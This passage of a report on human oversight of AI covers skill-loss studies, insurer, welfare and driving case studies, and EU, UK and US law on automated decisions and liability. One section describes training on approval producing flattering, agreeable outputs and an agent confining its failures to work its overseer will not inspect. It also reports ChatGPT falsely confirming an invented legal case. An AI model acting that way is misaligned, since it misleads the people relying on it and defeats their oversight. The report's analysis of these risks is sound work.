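Beginners may never acquire the skill that experts could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a programming task that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI.

Engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The engineers without AI probably scored higher partly because they made more mistakes with Trio and had to work out how to fix them.

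Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that scores in the AI group varied with how the engineers used the AI. Four engineers who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Four who kept asking the AI to fix their code did worst, averaging 24 per cent, and were also the slowest. These groups are tiny, and because the engineers chose their own approach, the stronger ones may simply have asked better questions.

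The quiz came straight after the task, so it could not show whether the difference lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 participants again after 48 hours. By then, 41 per cent of those who had used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. The AI group also scored lower on the wider quiz both times. However, the group without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one task, which may explain part of the difference. Time is a less likely explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result, because their two groups took almost equally long.

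Other experiments have found that using AI can either harm or improve people's later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations. A company that wants junior staff to become competent reviewers could therefore let them use AI but require them to explain the code, and occasionally test them without AI.

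### Whether weaker overseers train worse AI

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop between human skill and AI training. An alert overseer studies an agent's plan and may refuse it, while a tired or unpractised one approves it because it reads well. If developers treat approvals from both as success, training will favour whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those outputs make problems harder to notice, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable as evidence that the plans are good.

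This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer means that someone has checked the work. They also warn that an agent able to predict what work its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to that work.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine only has to judge the results, while someone overseeing an agent has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise actions. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their evidence that people's thinking is getting worse is weaker, since it relies partly on users' own accounts and on one study of brain activity during essay writing.

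An explanation helps only someone with the skill and attention to use it, and no display can fix an excessive workload. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and some of their own proposals are tools of this kind.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has shown this yet, and that a main alignment method learns from human ratings. If the raters favour fluent and agreeable answers, the method will produce more of them. On this view, such training would be acceptable if developers checked approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. Developers also increasingly use AI-generated feedback, which gives people fewer chances to correct the system.

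The separate steps in this argument have some support. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, and the GPT-4o update shows that a model trained on approval can become too agreeable. But nobody has yet observed the full cycle, in which using an AI makes its overseers less skilled and their approvals then make the next version worse. ChatGPT's users may have liked agreeable answers from the start, without any loss of skill. OpenAI also noticed the problem within days, which suggests that a developer can break the cycle by checking measures other than approval.

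Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that people regularly work without AI. This could also improve the training data. A hospital could have radiologists read a random 5 per cent of scans and record their answers before seeing the program's output. The program would still check those scans before the reports went out, so patients would lose little protection. The hospital would get labels that the program had not influenced, and a fall in the radiologists' accuracy on these scans would be an early warning of declining skill.

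A radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would read two of them this way, which may be too few to maintain a skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it, but their detection rate fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, practice without AI was not enough to prevent it.

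## How the arrangements have failed in practice

A skilled reviewer can still fail if the organisation doesn't provide the time, information or freedom to use that skill. Official inquiries have found failures of this kind in a fatal crash in Arizona and a welfare scheme in Australia. Similar claims against two American health insurers are still before the courts.

### Doctors who sign denials in batches

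American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require one of the insurer's doctors to review the claim first. If software flags the claim, this is formally an advisor arrangement.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how Cigna denied claims. Cigna kept a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. A program flagged claims that did not match the list, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

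That is 100 hours of work for 300,000 decisions. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 30 doctors over the same period. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the denials. A blood test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal, so it could learn little from appeals about how many of the unappealed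 denials were wrong.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot stop anyone getting care, because the review happens after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the system's development, said the list only picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. If he is right, many of the denials were correct even though nobody had read the file. But under their insurance plans, patients had been promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

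Patients sued over that promise in 2023. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because its medical directors used the software. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed. It held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

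The ruling only let part of the case continue, and to decide that, the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. Cigna (2025) denies breaking the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had by then scheduled the trial for November 2027.

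### A prediction that staff had to match

The case against UnitedHealth concerns a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. The industry critic Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

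The plaintiffs allege that the program overrode doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told Becker's that staff use the program "as a guide" to the care a patient may need and do not use it to decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

What happened to staff who departed from the estimate may matter more than the program's official purpose. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites the health news site STAT, which reported from internal documents that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1 per cent of the projected length. For a 20-day projection, that is about five hours. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If so, an employee who agreed with a patient's doctor that the patient needed another week had a strong reason not to say so, despite having the formal authority to do it.

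The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, patients won about 90 per cent of appeals, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 denials never re-examined. The 90 per cent figure covers only the denials that patients appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

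The US health department's inspector general found that UnitedHealthcare had reversed 99.7 per cent of the denials of nursing-facility admission that patients or their providers appealed. The findings were based on requests from June 2024, and two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company about them in July 2026. The reversal rate is strong evidence that the first review often failed, though it is weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed.

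*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. It is less clear that software caused the rise. In one internal test, an automated model made reviews faster and denials more frequent. The company's minutes attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, which is possible. The staff concluded that the data were troubling whether people or programs had made the decisions.

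The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's policies promised decisions by clinical staff and physicians. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes a March 2026 order requiring the company to disclose its documents about nH Predict, as well as the performance reviews and pay of the staff who handled the coverage claims. Those records could show whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the program. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action. The court expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027.

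### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Cigna's doctors had the power to refuse a denial, but the bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed usually did not. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", the person through whom an institution answers for its AI's decision. One banker said refused customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me".

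The staff often could not explain the system's decisions to customers. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise to the one who was refused. Two branch managers had seen customers refused because of bankruptcies that followed a medical crisis or a natural disaster. They thought the system had misjudged these customers, but had few ways to add the missing context or change the result. They wanted an explanation they could pass on, including what the customer could change to get a loan.

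Where AI directed the work, staff could disagree, but it was difficult. A recruiting director said that choosing anyone other than the AI's candidate "feels like the decision that needs defending". At a restaurant chain, a worker wanted to know why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. Explaining one day's assignment would not have helped, because the complaint was about the pattern. Workers could have raised it with a manager before the system was introduced, but they had fewer such conversations afterwards.

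Managers had a reasonable reply. A supply chain analyst complained that one person who ignores the system disrupts everyone else's work. The study does not show how common either experience is. It also drew each AI role mainly from one industry, so some of the complaints may be about banking or scheduling rather than AI.

### Invented sources

When lawyers have used AI in the assistant arrangement, courts have held them strictly responsible for the result. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline over an injury on a flight. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases, and it invented several. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing, without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real,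 and it had said yes.

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but existing rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after others questioned them, and he counted this heavily against them.

In a case before the High Court of England and Wales in 2025, a solicitor relied on research the client had done with AI. Of the 45 cases they cited, 18 did not exist. The court held the solicitor responsible for checking, but also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors.

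Consultants have made the same mistake. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report worth about A$440,000 to a government department, which published it. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood. The firm bore the cost, whereas courts usually sanction individual lawyers by name.

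The signer is easiest to blame in these cases. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, and the lawyers had access to sources other than the AI. Nobody had hidden the information from them or punished them for checking. Their managers were still partly responsible, since a firm that expects staff to use AI can require someone to open every source before a document is sent out.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

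On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car under a validator arrangement, in which a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

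Once Uber's software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting. The company had added this delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. It had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Vasquez therefore had to see the danger without help from the system, and she was looking at her phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about its drivers' boredom and complacency. Uber had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed its recordings of safety drivers.

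A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled privately with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The crash is a standard example of a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez made a serious mistake. Only that mistake was prosecuted, which left regulators and civil settlements to address the decisions that had made it more dangerous. In a later crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, a civil jury put part of the blame on the manufacturer.

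### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only their income for a longer period, often a whole year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

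Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The system would divide the year's earnings of A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assume an income of A$1,000 in each. If that income were too high for any benefit, the system would calculate a debt of A$6,500 (13 × A$500), although the person owed nothing.

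Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to prove they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The software proposed the debt and the government adopted it by default, so the only remaining check was left to the recipients, who were the least able to carry it out.

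Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful without new legislation. From 2017, members of a tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against it in individual cases. The government did not appeal, and the rulings were not public, so each one helped only one person and the scheme continued. The government did not concede in court until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. Deloitte attributed its invented quotation to that case.

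By then the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The royal commission into the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the department responsible for social policy had failed to give the cabinet crucial legal advice, and that Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

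The government repaid the money and, in September 2025, agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in 2025. Restoring the old checks would have reduced the harm, but using the averaging method as sole proof of a debt would still have been unlawful.

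### What Stanislav Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. The system then reported four more and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov's job was to pass his judgement to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and he told them it was a false alarm.

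The system relied only on what its satellites had detected, but Petrov knew that an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new, and he thought it was still unreliable. Operators of a separate set of instruments told him they could see no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of a launch.

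A calculation shows how much this knowledge could matter. Suppose the chance of an attack on any night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. If only one attack in 20 would begin with as few missiles as the system reported, the chance that this alarm was real falls to about 0.05 per cent.

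Petrov felt less certain, and later put the odds at about even. He told the BBC in 2013 that colleagues with purely military training would probably have reported an attack. The details come largely from his own interviews. He could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. The case is still good evidence that a person can improve on a machine when they have other information and understand the system well enough to doubt it. It does little to show that organisations can count on this, since Petrov had departed from procedure and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to complete his log.

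### Conditions that recur

| Case | Time to judge | Information apart from the system's | Cost of disagreeing | Who watched the overall results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | 1.2 seconds on average | Patient's file, unopened | A slower monthly scorecard | Managers tracked speed and savings |
| UnitedHealth (as alleged) | Not known | The patient's own doctors | Possible discipline | Inspector general and Senate, later |
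| Invented legal cases | Enough | Legal databases | None | Nobody at the firm |
| Uber | 0.2 seconds after the alarm | View of the road | None known | Uber seldom reviewed recordings |
| Robodebt | No routine reviewer | Pay records, no longer requested | Recipients had to prove their case | Officials did not act on lost appeals |
| Petrov | A few minutes | Other instruments and his training | Breach of procedure | Not applicable to a single alarm |

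Lack of time is the easiest of these conditions to detect. An organisation can divide the hours its reviewers work by the number of decisions they sign and ask whether anyone could do the job in that time. Cigna already had a spreadsheet that would have made it obvious that its reviewers had too little time.

More time would not have helped a bank employee who saw only the word "refused". The two insurers' staff could in principle have consulted a patient's file or doctor. But if a company measures staff by speed or by agreement with a prediction, using that information makes them look worse.

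The lawyers are an exception, because they had time, information and nothing to lose by checking. Better conditions make good oversight possible but do not guarantee it, so sanctions against individuals still have a place. These cases became public because something went wrong. Many organisations may work under similar conditions without a known disaster, either because their systems are better or nobody has counted the errors.

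An organisation has to assign someone to count successful appeals, because a doctor signing one denial cannot see that patients win nearly every appeal. That person also needs the power to act on the count. Officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme had many of the warning signs for more than two years before the government stopped using averaged income as proof of a debt.

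## How the law divides authority and liability

Robodebt was unlawful whoever checked it, but the legal position of most AI-assisted decisions depends on what a person did. Whether a person had to take part in a decision is a separate legal question from who pays if it was wrong. Data-protection and AI laws mostly deal with the first question, while negligence and product liability law deals with the second. Legislators and judges developed these rules at different times and for different purposes, so adding a reviewer can free an organisation from duties under one law and expose the reviewer to liability under another.

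### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Automatic refusal of an online loan application is the standard example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

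The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a company can always put a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed one version of it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had turned down an applicant, known as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. Those customers generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so the lender could not have explained it either.

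The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered SCHUFA's real authority and not just the bank's formal authority. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. This was the court's first interpretation of the article, according to Verfassungsblog (2023).

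The judgment sets no numerical threshold for when a score's influence on a decision is too strong. A score that settles 98 of 100 applications would almost certainly be too strong, but one that settles 60 might not be. The judgment also concerned a score produced by an outside agency. If a bank scores applicants itself and a loan officer then decides, the dispute is likely to be about whether the officer did enough for the decision not to be "solely" automated.

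The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council agreed its position on the wider package in October 2026. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing Article 22 applies until they agree.

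### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender can now refuse loans automatically without first showing that an exception applies. But it must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

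These safeguards apply only to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define the phrase, though it lets ministers do so by regulation. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives five criteria in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
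- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data.

The person has to do this for every decision, before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. On that reading, a weekly sample like the one in the last stage of Utah's acne pilot would leave most prescriptions solely automated. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a manager looks at the records from an automated clocking-in system before deciding whether to warn an employee about lateness.

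Most of these criteria describe the reviewer's position rather than how well they review. The analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip trial had training and authority, yet they usually chose the agent's option. Whether such a review counts as meaningful depends on how strictly the regulator interprets the requirement to affect the outcome. The Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, even if nobody ever uses that opportunity.

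The ICO says companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). It is collecting evidence on AI agents for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

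### What an official has to find out

Once a person is meaningfully involved, the special safeguards no longer apply, even if the AI strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty provides some of the missing protection when the decision-maker is a public body.

The duty comes from a dispute in the 1970s over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not established whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the education secretary had not taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed.

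Huq would apply this duty to the AI as well as to the case. If a housing officer relied heavily on a program that ranks applicants by need, the council would have to ask whether the program was suitable and properly tested, however carefully the officer read an applicant's file. The more the council relied on the ranking, the more it would have to find out. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where the main inputs came from or how good they were.

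The duty is easier to meet than this may suggest, because judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, as the court explained in a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough when AI contributes heavily to a decision. Huq thinks it is, because facts about the AI's reliability may become central to whether the decision was rational. This is an argument about how courts should extend an old rule. It is attractive because the duty falls on the authority that chose the program, as critics of blaming the signer would want.

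### What the EU's AI Act gives overseers

The GDPR and its British successor are mainly about the rights of the person affected. The EU's AI Act also regulates the conditions in which the overseer works. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that overseers can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

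- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If both people know the system's output, their judgments may not be very independent.

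Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it may pose a serious risk. For a large company, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

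These rules do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. The Act does assign the duties, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that an overseer should catch.

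The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers no legal interpretation, but it defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves decisions, which would exclude a reviewer who merely has the right training. The paper starts from Sterz and colleagues' conditions and adds what employers must provide, including enough time, decent working conditions and freedom to override without fear of the consequences.

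One of its examples is a program that Poland's public employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the program, but that authority was weak in practice. They had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.

The paper also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer could formally comply with Article 26 by assigning people like these to oversee its system.

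The EDPS therefore proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and design the oversight accordingly. The proposal resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, but it covers a company's own software as well as a score bought from an agency.

### American rules for insurers and employers

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, so much of the law comes from the states. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. People will have the right to advance notice and an explanation, and often to opt out. Under a test close to the British one, a business is exempt from these duties if a person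 knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Several states have special rules for health insurers, and these rules differ in what they require of the doctor. The dispute over Cigna's batch denials showed that a doctor's signature can reflect very little review.

| State | In force since | Rule for denials on medical grounds |
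|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A licensed physician or other qualified clinician must decide, and any AI must take account of the individual patient's circumstances |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona | Mid-2026 | A medical director must review each denial, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

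If a rule requires only that a physician decide, an insurer could argue that clicking "submit" is a decision. Arizona's wording is harder to satisfy with a click alone, since a doctor who has not opened the file can hardly have used independent judgement. But a regulator would still need records of what the doctor read and for how long. None of these rules requires an insurer to find out how often its doctors' denials are wrong.

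### Three ways to claim compensation

A decision that complies with all these rules can still do harm, and separate laws determine who pays for it. Suppose a program misses a bleed on a head scan, a radiologist agrees with the program's result, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient could bring three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Who pays | What the patient must show | How the radiologist's review matters |
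|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The radiologist, or her insurer | She fell below the standard of a competent radiologist, and this caused the harm | It is the conduct on trial |
| Employer's liability | The hospital | An employee was negligent, or the hospital itself was careless | If she was careful, only the hospital's own conduct is left |
| Product liability | The program's maker | The program was defective and caused the harm | The maker may argue that the program was safe when a radiologist checked it |

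Under vicarious liability, a patient can usually collect from the hospital, but only if someone was negligent. If the program failed in a way that no competent radiologist would have noticed, the patient has to show that the hospital chose, tested or monitored it badly. That claim best matches the institutional view of responsibility, but it may also be the hardest to prove, because the evidence is in procurement files and error logs that the patient has never seen.

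Under EU product liability law, an injured person must prove that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect and that this caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after that date. Under the directive, courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

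The directive also limits how far a maker can avoid liability by blaming the overseer. If a defective program and a careless radiologist together cause an injury, the patient can still claim the full amount from the maker, which may then try to recover some of it from the hospital. The maker's better defence is that the program was not defective. Every program misses some bleeds, and a maker that disclosed the miss rate and told hospitals to check every scan will say that its product was as safe as anyone could expect. The patient could reply that the maker can foresee tired radiologists trusting a good program.

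The directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data. Someone who wrongly loses a loan or a job offer would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation. The AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims against careless users.

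The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and are badly placed to identify the risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The developer is usually best able to prevent a fault in the model, but only a hospital can give its radiologists enough time to check the model's output.

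### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

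As in Uber's fatal crash, a person had to watch the road while software steered. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and had accepted responsibility for the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure they were paying attention, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

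In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It put the compensation at $129 million and added punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone:

Tesla's bill = 33% × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

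The jury treated the driver's inattention as serious fault and still held the manufacturer liable for making it more likely or more dangerous. In the criminal case over Uber's crash, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The percentages of fault had a limited effect on what Tesla owed, since more than four-fifths of it was punitive damages. Under the new EU directive, a bystander injured by a defective car could claim all of the compensation from its maker even if the driver was also at fault, although European awards are usually far smaller.

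One verdict is weak evidence of how later cases will be decided. Another jury could divide the fault differently on similar facts, and a radiologist's situation differs from that of a driver who has taken his eyes off the road. But a company that relies on a person to catch its system's errors can no longer assume, at least in an American court, that the person will bear all the blame for missing one.

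### How mock jurors judge doctors

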